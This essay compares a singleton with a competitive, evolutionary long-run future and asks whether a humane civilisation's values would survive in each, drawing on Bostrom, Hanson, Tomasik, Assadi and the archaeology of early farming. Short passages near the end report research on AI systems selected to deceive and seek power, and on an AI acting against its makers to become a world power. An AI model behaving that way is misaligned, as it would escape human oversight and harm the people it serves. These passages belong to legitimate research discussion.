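# Singleton or Darwinian competition: which will shape the long-run future, and how much a humane civilisation matters in each

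## The two futures and why humaneness is in question

Civilisation may have millions of years ahead of it, and nobody knows what will steer it. Much of the discussion considers two broad possibilities. The world could come under a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level, which sets a course and may hold to it. Or it could have an evolutionary (or Darwinian) future, in which competition between states, firms, cultures or machines drives events in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Which of these comes about affects whether it matters, in the very long run, if today's civilisation is humane or barbaric.

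Whether civilisation is humane obviously matters to people now alive. Whether the difference would still show after ten thousand years, or ten million, is much less obvious, and the simplest answer is that it depends on which future arrives. If a singleton forms, somebody gives it its values, and it may keep them indefinitely. People who grew up in a society that restrains cruelty will probably build a different singleton from people who grew up under a tyranny, so the society they come from matters enormously. If competition continues with nobody in control, whatever multiplies fastest takes over whether the world began humane or barbaric, and eventually no observer could tell how it began.

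Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, set out most of the pieces of this argument. Tomasik sees the present as an unusual period, in which much of what people care about is a by-product of evolution that does little to help them multiply but still shapes events. A central authority could preserve such values. If populations instead grow until resources run short, Tomasik expects that humane concern for the powerless "will likely fade away". Tomasik leaves open which will happen, and warns that theoretical arguments about the far future are flimsy, since it is often easy to build convincing ones for contradictory conclusions. That warning applies to the simple argument, which rests on the uncertain assumptions that a singleton would keep the values it began with and that competition leads to the same place from every starting point.

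### Humaneness, stability and the weight of the far future

Humaneness is the extent to which a society's norms and institutions restrain cruelty and give weight to the interests of others, including the weak. Barbarity, at the other end of the scale, is rule by violence and fear, with little concern for outsiders or the powerless. *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Tomasik, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) describes contemporary society as "remarkably humane by historical standards", in contrast to the many past societies that ran on violent takeover, fear and oppression. Because that record is grim, today's society can be humane by comparison and still contain plenty of cruelty.

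Social stability, the continuity of peace and working institutions, is different from humaneness. Wars and collapses often bring cruelty, but stable societies can be cruel too. Ancient Sparta kept its institutions for centuries while its citizens lived off the labour of the helots, a subject population they held down by terror. Tomasik lists Sparta alongside totalitarian states and the mafia as effective forms of government in which ruthlessness among leaders is more common than compassion.

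A cruel society might last longer than a decent one in some conditions. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Guive Assadi quotes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argued that because a totalitarian world state would have no rivals, it could stagnate without falling behind, and that stagnation could make the regime safer. Keeping the peace therefore preserves whatever kind of society is in place.

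Many writers think the far future matters a great deal, mainly because of its size. An extremely large number of people could eventually live, and Assadi points out that their lives could also differ widely in quality, so a good future may be vastly more valuable than a mediocre one. Anyone who thinks that suffering and happiness matter equally whenever they occur will conclude that most of what matters lies ahead. Some also think that the present has unusual influence over the future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people now alive may see moments of lock-in, in which certain values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent.

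Others do not accept this. Some hold that we have no duty to bring future people into existence, or that nobody can foresee the effects of an action so far ahead. People also disagree about whether a long future would be good. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, contrasts the philosopher Derek Parfit, who believed that our descendants "might" make the future very good, with pessimists such as David Benatar. Some pessimists think that the suffering in human lives makes them not worth starting, but they can still give great weight to making the far future less terrible.

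### What a singleton is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were close enough to challenge it. Several singletons could coexist in a universe large enough to keep them permanently out of contact.

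The definition takes in some very different arrangements:

- A democratic world republic, or a world dictatorship.
- A superintelligent AI so powerful that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. It might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life.
- A set of shared values, if all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept fundamentally the same goals.
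- A self-enforcing moral code. The code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people keep it, and can monitor one another well enough, outsiders do better by joining, and it can spread to everyone. To count as a singleton it must also prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole world.

These can all solve global coordination problems, in which each actor does what suits it and all end up worse off, as in an arms race. A singleton need not have a central bureaucracy or a single mind, and it could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Under the looser requirement in a later EA Forum entry (2021), humanity has to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

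None of this makes a singleton good. In a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1998), still looking for a definition, linked the idea to global efficiency but said this left open what the efficiency was for. The published paper allows for singletons that are "good, bad, or neutral". Both a world republic devoted to everyone's welfare and a tyranny devoted to its ruler's glory would qualify.

A bad singleton would be worse than a bad state, though, because the usual remedies depend on neighbours, and a singleton has none. When one country adopts a ruinous system, others overtake or invade it, some of its people leave, and foreign technologies and examples reach it. Bostrom thought a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it block every internal challenge. He also thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one.

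On that view, much depends on the founders, the people or systems whose values a singleton embodies when it forms. The self-enforcing code fits this view awkwardly because it might have no founders in the usual sense. It would also have won by spreading better than its rivals, so competition would have shaped the singleton before it formed.

### What an evolutionary future is

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors pushes the world onto a path that almost none of them would have chosen. The actors who were dominant before the competition took effect would have set some course if they could have chosen deliberately, and a future is evolutionary if it differs from that course persistently and significantly. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied does not qualify, because the parties could have agreed to it.

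The rise of agriculture is Assadi's historical example. Farming yields more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land with hunter-gatherers, who moved away, died or took up farming. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they replaced. Nobody decided on this, and nobody could have organised a worldwide decision against it with Stone Age technology.

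The definition of an evolutionary future, like that of a singleton, allows for both good and bad versions. Some are bleak. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines a highly sophisticated economy with no conscious beings left. But people could also end up better off in a future they would not have chosen.

For Assadi, competition makes a future evolutionary only if it emerged from uncoordinated actions that served no coherent purpose, rather than being set up for a purpose. A government that creates a market with laws on fraud, safety and pollution, for example, is using rivalry between firms as a tool, and can change the rules if it dislikes the results.

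The same market can look different once we consider competition between governments. If each government hesitates to tighten its rules for fear of falling behind the others, nobody has chosen the rules in the relevant sense. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes such a race to the bottom, in which safety trades off against growth, so the most reckless companies or countries grow faster.

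The two futures do not exhaust the possibilities. Humanity could go extinct first. Competition could also lose its grip without any world government, and Assadi names two ways: strong coordination among many separate powers, or a strong defensive advantage, a condition in which holding resources is much cheaper than seizing them, so that a community can ignore its rivals and live as it likes. (Very tight coordination might itself count as a singleton on Bostrom's broad definition.)

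Mixtures of the two are also possible. The essay *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* puts bacteria at one extreme, each cell fighting for resources with none to spare for anything else, and a singleton at the other. Today's world falls between them, since states compete over most things but agreed to stop using CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer.

The order in which the two futures occur also matters. As Assadi notes, a world government that lasted a million years and then broke up into rivals would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can still support life. If competition came first, it could change what people want over many centuries, and a singleton could then form and make those changes permanent. Humanity would then be choosing its future with values that competition had already changed.

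### How selection works outside biology

The claim that competition erases the past rests on natural selection, which requires little to start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that cause the difference. In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey and leave more cubs, which inherit the long legs, so the trait spreads through the population over generations.

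Fitness here means, broadly, the rate at which a type of agent, practice or institution multiplies or gains resources relative to others. Small differences in fitness compound over time. Suppose one type grows by 1% a year and another by 2%, and the faster type starts as one hundredth of the total. After a thousand years it makes up more than 99%. If it had started a hundred times rarer, it would have reached the same share about 470 years later. The faster type takes over whatever the starting mixture, which only affects how long the takeover takes.

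Selection does not require genes. The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, treated the economy as a mechanism that selects among firms' actions. Whatever their owners' motives, firms that make a profit survive and "those who suffer losses disappear" (quoted in Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). A firm may prosper by foresight or by luck. Other firms then copy what it did, and this copying plays the role of inheritance.

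Selection among states has often happened through war. According to *Spread of the cycles*, early agricultural states had an estimated three times the population density of farming regions without a state. They could feed armies, and they spread at the expense of less productive neighbours, as larger states did with smaller ones.

Cultures can disappear while their members survive. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* reports that clans of New Guinea gardeners died out at a rate of about 10% every 25 years, which would eliminate roughly a third of them in a century. Survivors of a defeated group often joined the winners and adopted their ways. Culture can also change faster than genes because people learn from teachers, peers and books as well as from parents, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Birth rates still affect which cultures spread. Bostrom contrasts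 the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and whose women have nine children on average, with a voluntary extinction movement whose supporters have none.

Fitness can depend on cooperation as well as brutality. The groups that win wars are often those whose institutions best foster cooperation among their members. Tomasik likewise expects powerful agents to keep cooperating with one another because they benefit from it. Concern for those who have nothing to offer in return is the part of humaneness most at risk.

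Digital minds, whether artificial intelligences or computer emulations of human brains, could meet Lewontin's conditions better than any animal does. They could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would not need to grow up. Bostrom suggests that a population of emulated people might double in days or less. Much depends on who or what selects them, and on whether they compete under rules someone has chosen. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) distinguishes present language models, which it describes as essentially helpful, from agents selected for their ability to grow and reproduce independently, which could evolve values that conflict with ours.

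However, selection does not always erase what came before. If each of two types does better when it is rare, both can persist in a stable mixture. Selection can also act only on variants that exist. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AI systems after human control has lapsed, and proves that any alignment with human interests that people had built in earlier disappears in the long run if a fully self-directed type is present. The result therefore depends on somebody having created that type, or let it arise, before control lapsed.

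## How competition could eliminate what people value

Competition could penalise most of what people value until it gradually disappears, even without a war, plague or other disaster. This danger is usually called value erosion. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes how it might happen in a world that keeps getting richer and more sophisticated. He presents it as a possibility rather than a prediction, in order to weaken an optimism he calls the Panglossian view. The name comes from Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who thought that everything happens for the best.

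### The Panglossian view

Optimists might expect evolution, whether biological or cultural, to keep producing good things if we leave it alone, because its record so far is impressive. Life began as simple replicators and went on to produce animals with minds, then language and science. In the past few centuries, human lives have also become much longer and richer.

Bostrom objects that the progress may have been luck. Suppose that life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it appears, before any observers evolve. All observers would then live on the remaining planets and look back on an unbroken run of success, just as they would if life nearly always flourished. Their planet's successful past therefore gives them no reason to prefer either hypothesis. This is an observation selection effect, because the conditions that allow anyone to make an observation also limit what they can find.

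The effect applies only to the steps that observers need in order to exist. People could have wondered about their origins in a world where living standards never rose, so the gains of the past two centuries need another explanation. Bostrom also allows that a careful study of evolutionary history might overcome the problem.

His other objection is more important to the argument. Even if the rise of intelligent life was almost inevitable, the same process could now have a different result. Our capacities for love, play and curiosity spread because they suited the conditions our ancestors lived in, and conditions can change.

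### Mindless outsourcers and endless work

Both of Bostrom's scenarios involve uploading, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. An upload could copy itself and work for a living.

In the first scenario, engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which creates pressure to standardise. Uploads then start paying others to do what they used to do themselves. An upload might give up arithmetic because a specialist firm does it better, then hire a language module to express its thoughts, and finally let an executive module read its goals and manage its affairs. Some uploads would rather keep their minds whole, but they are less efficient and over time lose out to those that outsource.

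Competition could produce a sophisticated economy in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom compares its inhabitants to today's companies and states, which are complex and capable but which most people assume feel nothing and matter only because of the people in them. He worries that nobody would be there to benefit from the economy's great wealth, but he has no objection to minds that run on silicon.

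This scenario depends on two unknowns. The first is whether minds work best in roughly human-sized bundles. A mathematics module might have to fit one particular language module, and both might have to fit one executive module, in which case splitting them up would gain nothing. (Companies similarly do many jobs in-house because arranging to buy them in can cost more.) Bostrom doubts that we can count on minds working best this way, because human minds evolved under limits that software does not share, such as being unable to copy skills from other brains or exchange data with them at high speed. The second unknown is whether efficient work requires consciousness. If it does, the outsourcers would have some kind of experience, however strange.

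Bostrom calls the second scenario "all work and no fun". Workers stay conscious, but humour, friendship, art, sport and everything else people do for its own sake disappear because they take time away from competing. The most competitive way to live might be endless repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Such workers would not necessarily be miserable. Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, warns against judging this by imagining how we would feel in their place. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of the book, employers would probably copy people who like working, and uploads would escape some present causes of unhappiness, such as injury. It is unclear whether happiness makes anyone work harder. Assadi suggests that digital minds could evolve to enjoy their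 work more or to be more afraid of doing it badly. Competition selects for output, which either feeling might raise.

### Our evolutionary disequilibrium

These scenarios can seem far-fetched because people today spend a lot of time and money on things that do nothing for their reproductive success. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would accept him, but hardly anyone does this. Couples in rich countries usually have far fewer children than they could support.

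Bostrom argues that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium. Our desires evolved when wanting sex and caring for the resulting children was enough to produce descendants. Contraception separated sex from reproduction, and evolution has not had time to respond. If technology and society somehow stayed as they are, he expects people would evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong dislike of birth control. A culture that favours large families might spread sooner than genes for these traits.

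The disequilibrium also helps to explain why people have become richer. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) puts world economic growth over the previous three decades at about 3% a year and population growth at just over 1%. The economist Thomas Malthus had argued that rising incomes could not last, because when the poor earn more, more of their children survive, and the larger population brings incomes back down to subsistence. He was wrong about the past two centuries because economies grew faster than he expected and people in rich countries chose to have fewer children.

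Population growth is limited because most people do not want the largest possible family and because humans reproduce slowly. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about fifteen years to mature. Uploading would remove the second limit. A population that doubled every week would multiply more than four thousand trillion times in a year, and no economy could keep pace. Even a civilisation that spread in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources far more slowly, because the space it can reach grows only as a power of time, while an unchecked population grows exponentially.

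Even if most people were reluctant to copy themselves, a few enthusiasts would be enough to drive this competition. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that some people alive today would upload their minds to computers if they could, make many copies, and gladly give up leisure to make more. Unless society limited copying, the number of uploads would rise until the average one earned barely enough to pay for the hardware that ran it. A guaranteed minimum income for every copy would bankrupt any government that offered it. With incomes that low, little would be left for art, leisure, or helping anyone who could not pay.

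### Would showing off save art and play?

People made art and held celebrations in the Pleistocene, long before modern wealth and contraception, so disequilibrium does not explain everything we do that seems useless. One explanation is that such behaviour advertises qualities that are hard to see directly. Only a healthy peacock can carry a heavy tail, so peahens can take the tail as evidence of good genes. If wit and music work in the same way, they might survive in a competitive future because they are demanding.

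Bostrom thinks we should not rely on display to preserve what we value. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads that copy themselves do not need. There may also be less wasteful ways to prove one's worth. A bank deciding on a loan looks at account statements more than at the applicant's watch, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify what it can do. Even if extravagant display survived, it might take a form we would not want to save. Gang violence can be a form of display, and so were the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth.

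### How fast a small advantage takes over

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep their consciousness and their interest in doing things for their own sake. If outcompeted, they might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom counts both outcomes as disasters, the second because others would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

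Suppose one type starts with 1% of all resources and its growth rate exceeds everyone else's by a constant *s* per year, with continuous compounding. It will hold half of all resources after ln(99)/*s*, or about 4.6/*s*, years. This is how long the ratio of its resources to everyone else's takes to rise from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1, since that ratio multiplies by e^(*st*) over *t* years.

| Growth advantage per year | Years to go from 1% to half | Years to go from 1% to 99% |
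|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 920 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 0.01% | 46,000 | 92,000 |

Even the time in the bottom row is short for a civilisation that lasts millions of years. Starting out rare only delays the takeover. With a 1% advantage, a type that begins with a billionth of all resources reaches half in about 2,070 years. This is why Bostrom sees little hope in keeping such types rare.

A type's share of total wealth can shrink even as it grows richer. Suppose the slower type starts with 99% of the wealth and grows at 1% a year, while the faster type grows at 2%. After 460 years the slower type's share has fallen to half, but it is 99 times richer than when it started, so its members might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

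The table assumes that the advantage stays constant, that nobody acts against it, and that the slower type has no protected niche. The result changes a great deal if any of these assumptions fails.

A faster type whose advantage fades may never reach a share of one half. Getting there takes yearly advantages that add up to about 460 percentage points. An advantage that starts at 1% a year and halves every century never adds up to more than about 144 points, so the faster type's share never gets above roughly 4%, however long the competition lasts. If new conditions reverse the advantage, that share falls.

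Growth must also end at some point. An economy that grew by 1% a year for 10,000 years would multiply by about 10^43. Once total resources stop growing, the faster-growing type can increase its share only at the expense of others, and shares stay fixed if property is secure and owners refuse to sell. Bostrom doubts that property would stay secure, since a much more powerful group could seize what it wanted or influence governments to write unfair laws. He does not think that eudaemonic agents would necessarily lose an open war, though, because the two types would probably not line up on opposite sides. If agents could commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, some eudaemonic ones might negotiate a place in the winning coalition and be safe afterwards.

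Policy can also stop the takeover. Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. Suppose a government takes a fixed fraction of the faster-growing type's holdings every year and gives it to the slower type. If the levy is smaller than the growth advantage, the slower type's share of all resources settles at the levy divided by the advantage. With an advantage of 1% a year, a levy of 0.5% preserves half of all resources for the slower type, and a levy of 0.1% preserves a tenth. But the levy has to apply everywhere, because a country that imposed it alone would grow more slowly than its neighbours, and selection would start again between countries. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

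If the slower type has a niche where it does better than its rivals, its share falls only to the size of that niche. But the niche protects the type's values only if its members keep them. If 0.1% of members joined the rivals each year and none returned, an otherwise stable population would halve in about 700 years.

### Farming as a precedent

The spread of farming, Assadi's example of a change that nobody chose, shows how the calculation can work out in practice. The shift is puzzling because early farmers often got fewer calories for their effort than foragers did. *Spread of the cycles* explains it by population density. Foraging yields plenty of food for the effort while people are few, but as numbers rise, wild food runs short and each extra hour brings in less. Farmers with plenty of land to clear did not face this problem at first, so above a certain density planting made sense. People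 could go back to foraging, and some did. So many of the individual steps may have been sensible choices, even though nobody chose the overall result.

Farmers also had more children. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports a comparison of 200 cemeteries suggesting that births per woman in the Levant rose from about 4.5 to 10. Estimates for prehistory rest on indirect evidence, but some living populations show a similar pattern. *Demography of grandmothering* reports that among the Agta of the Philippines, settled mothers, who cultivate more, have 7.7 children on average, compared with 6.6 for mobile mothers, who forage more. If the children survived equally well and a generation lasted 27 years, the settled group would grow almost 0.6% a year faster than the mobile group, enough to go from 1% of the population to half in about 800 years. Equal survival is a generous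 assumption, since settlement tends to spread disease.

The newcomers did largely replace the foragers in much of Europe. As farming spread there between 6500 and 4000 BCE, people descended from Anatolian farmers mixed with local hunter-gatherers and came to supply 70–100% of the ancestry, according to *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026). The study also found that people with about half hunter-gatherer ancestry lasted some 3,000 years longer in the wetlands and river valleys around the lower Rhine and Meuse than in most of Europe. Farmers' methods worked poorly there, and wild food was plentiful. These people took up some farming, and apparently took in women from farming communities, but kept hunting and fishing. Around 2500 BCE a new population arrived and replaced more than 80% of the local ancestry, so the protected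 niche had delayed their replacement but not prevented it.

The evidence that farming made people worse off is more mixed. Studies in the 1980s found that people became shorter and showed more signs of bone disease when they took up farming. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* says that later work has confirmed this, with some exceptions, and points to narrower diets, a greater risk of famine, and infections that spread in settled communities as causes. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found that growth suffered after farming arrived, then took 6,000 years to recover.

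Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023) found a more varied pattern in a much larger study, *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, which measured 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. In some regions people had begun to get shorter before farming started. Height and weight stayed fairly stable in the Levant and China, where people domesticated crops gradually and continued to forage. In Central and Northern Europe people grew taller at about the time that the ability to digest milk as an adult was spreading. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* also describes changes that differed from region to region.

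Signs of disease in bones are also hard to interpret. *From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviews what archaeologists call the osteological paradox, in which a healthier population can leave sicker-looking skeletons. Bone damage takes time to develop, so a frail person who dies quickly may leave clean bones, while a tougher person who survives the same illness for years develops visible damage. More damage among early farmers might therefore mean that more of them fell ill, or that more of them survived.

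The case of farming is evidence that a way of life can spread because it supports more people, whether or not it makes them healthier. It is weaker evidence that competition makes life worse. In the very long run, farming may even have made life better, since it made possible the cities and science that let people today live perhaps three times as long as their Pleistocene ancestors.

### A race to colonise space

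Wealth on Earth might protect slower types for a while, but unclaimed territory does not. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled settlers spreading from star to star, with whoever arrived first keeping what they found. A "seed" lands at a star and starts a colony, which grows for a while and then uses its resources to launch more seeds, some of which die on the way. The settlers choose how long to stay, how fast and how tough to make the seeds, and how far to send them.

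Suppose a colony waits until it has built 1,000 seeds before launching them, and one in 100 survives the journey. On average it founds ten new colonies. A rival that launches as soon as it has built 100 seeds founds only one on average, but its seeds arrive sooner. The rival's line never becomes more numerous at the front, but it stays ahead and has first choice of the stars. Hanson shows that, for this reason, settlers at the leading edge travel at the highest average speed that still lets each colony replace itself, with an average of one seed per colony surviving to found another. A colony that used a tenth of its resources for music would take longer to build its seeds and would fall behind.

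Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier. If the settlers left behind kept their ancestors' preferences, he expects they would hurry to catch up rather than stay and build lasting civilisations.

The conclusion depends heavily on Hanson's assumptions. Settlers must differ enough in their values, and be free enough to act on them, for selection to favour some over others. Hanson also assumes that nobody can enforce claims to empty stars, that technology has stopped improving, and that the race has gone on long enough for the fastest strategy to win. He admits that slower settlers with quite different values might follow the first wave and use what it left behind. A second wave at 79% of the first one's speed would cover only about half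 the volume, but that would still be an enormous amount of territory.

The distance settlers travel in each journey also affects how much selection can change their values. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act on. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in hops of ten light years would take about 10,000 generations. Settlers who crossed most of that distance in one journey would go through very few, and might arrive with much the same values as when they left. Hanson (2008), in a later and more popular account, says that the character of the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

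### Why selection is hard to see today

This kind of selection may be hard to see today. Many practices that seem to put a country at a disadvantage are widespread and persist for decades. Assadi's example is that many countries regulate nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer.

Assadi gives two reasons not to take much comfort from this. One is that present wealth may not last. Most people now live well above subsistence, so they can afford to do things that bring no competitive benefit. But income per person cannot rise forever if there is a limit to the wealth obtainable from a fixed stock of resources. Population could then grow until most people live near subsistence again, making the modern period a short break between two Malthusian ages. Hanson calls the modern period the "dream time", a term Tomasik borrows.

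The other reason is that modern conditions usually change before selection has had time to spread whatever works best under them. In the 250 years or so since the Industrial Revolution began, a type that grew 0.1% a year faster than the rest would have gone from 1% of the total to about 1.3%, and the next wave of technology might cancel its advantage. If technology eventually stops changing, the same small advantage would have thousands of years to accumulate.

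This makes the present poor evidence for either side. We would expect to see no visible selection whether competition were about to return in force or people had escaped it for good. Ideas are a partial exception because they already compete for attention and, as Tomasik notes, adapt to what human minds find appealing.

Selection might change populations of digital minds even before technology slows down, because they could reproduce so quickly. If one type of upload doubled every week and the rest every two weeks, the faster type would go from 1% of the population to half in about three months.

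Some writers have applied these arguments to artificial intelligence without assuming that anyone will upload a brain. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that commercial and military competition will favour AI systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. As AI replaces both, people could lose their influence even if no AI system tries to seize it.

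## What could stop the competition, and how likely that is

Bostrom considers two ways to keep competition from eliminating what people value. People could stop harmful types of agent from appearing, or they could change the conditions so that those types no longer spread fastest. He thinks prevention would fail, and that only a singleton could keep the conditions changed for long.

### Why Bostrom thinks it takes a singleton

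Bostrom would try to prevent new types from arising only where they pose specific dangers, for example through laws against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values. Digital minds can be copied very accurately, and an upload could check each copy against the original before running it. Parents could also screen embryos for unwanted mutations. But Bostrom points out that these checks would miss the new types that arise when people learn, pick up new ideas or give themselves new abilities. Modules from different minds may also behave unpredictably when combined. Ruling all of this out would mean banning experiment and reform, and he thinks a world without them would be undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, since some people alive now would already choose to copy themselves without limit.

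Changing the conditions is more promising. Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already help to decide who prospers, so adjusting them would not override a natural order. The society only has to protect a niche for eudaemonic agents, which it can do without suppressing every competitor. Robots that feel nothing, for example, could own property and still leave everyone better off if they added more to total wealth than they took.

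Voluntary giving would probably not protect that niche. Suppose a million people want worthwhile lives to exist in the distant future. Each sees that one person's contribution will make almost no difference and spends the money on something else, so the niche disappears even though everyone wanted to keep it. Protecting it therefore requires a government to collect taxes and enforce rules, but a government that does this while its rivals care only about output falls behind them. A government that foresaw this decline might drop its protections early, in which case competition would change policy long before any rival pulled ahead.

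A singleton escapes this problem because it has no rivals to punish it for giving up some output. It would still have to prevent new rivals from emerging inside it or in distant colonies. Bostrom suggests that it could give every coloniser a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, or could delay colonising space until it knew how to do this reliably.

His conclusion is less sweeping than it sounds, because he counts a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a self-enforcing moral code, as a singleton. It is close to the claim that only worldwide coordination can stop worldwide competition. It is also conditional, because nobody knows that unchecked competition would end terribly. The main possibility it leaves out is that communities might not need to coordinate, because nobody could threaten them.

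According to Assadi, any one of three conditions might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a strong defensive advantage. None of them is guaranteed to do so. A world government, for instance, might have the power to stop a harmful competition but never use it.

### World government by consent or conquest

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within a territory. Assadi extends the territory to everywhere that humans or their successors live. A government with that monopoly could ban practices that give a short-term advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants, much as countries now ban some kinds of pollution.

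National leaders might create a world government by consent, handing over power gradually. International bodies today rely mostly on rewards and mild penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries use civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are seeking weapons, but it cannot force anyone to comply. If such bodies gained the power to enforce their decisions, they would become a world government. The United States is a partial precedent, which Assadi describes in the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. The American states peacefully replaced a weak confederation with a stronger federal constitution, although it took a civil war to decide whether a state could leave.

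Hanson has suggested that national elites are already merging into a global one, which could in time act as a kind of world government. For example, very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning. Assadi has come to doubt that this is a steady trend. Elites seem to grow closer in some periods and further apart in others. Europe's royal families were closely related before the First World War, and educated people in medieval Europe shared Latin, the Church and the great universities.

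A new religion or ideology might also unite the world in a way nobody now expects. An observer in the year 600 asking whether one state would come to rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered the Byzantine and Persian empires and missed the rise of Islam.

The other route is conquest, which becomes easier if one country grows much faster than the rest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% through the Industrial Revolution, and Britain went from being politically marginal to being a leading power. The United States and China now each have roughly 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take one country to, say, 95%.

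That would be a much bigger jump than Britain's. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15% of world output to about 75%. Reaching 95% would require a gain of more than 100-fold. A country that grew ten percentage points a year faster than everyone else would pass 75% after about 29 years and 95% after about 47. Its rivals would have that time to copy the technology, steal it or attack.

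Artificial intelligence might shorten the process. Automation has not made human labour worthless so far, partly because it raises the value of the tasks that machines cannot do. If machines could do everything, no such tasks would remain to hold back growth, and some conventional economic models then allow it to accelerate enormously. AI systems could also speed up the research further by designing better AI systems.

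According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a country or coalition that became much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could be a world government in practice. An AI system acting against its makers' wishes might also become that powerful. But rapid progress does not by itself produce a single winner, because the balance of power may hardly change if several countries accelerate at about the same time.

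Stagnation among rivals would have the same effect as a spurt of growth, but more slowly. If half of the world economy stopped growing while the other half grew by 2% a year, the growing half would produce 95% of world output after about 150 years.

Greater wealth doesn't always give a country the power to conquer others, though. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it has aimed at Seoul make attacking it extremely dangerous. New weapons could also let a country conquer others without dominating them economically. If only one country learned to block nuclear missiles, it might be able to threaten everyone else without fear of retaliation. If every country learned to block them, the one with the best conventional forces might be able to dominate instead.

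### Coordination between separate powers

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it unless a state manages it or enforces property rights. Each herder gets the whole benefit of an extra cow but suffers only part of the harm from overgrazing. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that people often solve such problems without a state, by making and enforcing their own rules.

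Assadi retells Ostrom's case of the fishery at Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats would not interfere with one another. They drew lots for starting spots, and each boat moved along one spot every day. The fishers could enforce the system themselves because anyone who cheated would be in somebody else's spot. Governments did something comparable worldwide when they agreed by treaty to restrict CFCs, although no higher authority could compel them to.

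Both cases were relatively easy. Fishers can see each other's boats, and CFCs were a small part of the economy that manufacturers could replace. A ban on copying digital minds, or on the fastest method of settling space, would require governments to give up something much more valuable, and cheating might be hard to detect.

Assadi uses the political scientist James Fearon's work on war to explain why agreements fail when the stakes are high. Wars destroy lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree on who would probably win and divide the prize accordingly. Leaders sometimes fail to reach such a deal because they misjudge the situation. For example, the First World War might not have happened if the governments that started it had known it would be a total war. But Fearon showed that even rational leaders can fail to agree, either because they have private information or because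 they cannot commit to keeping a promise.

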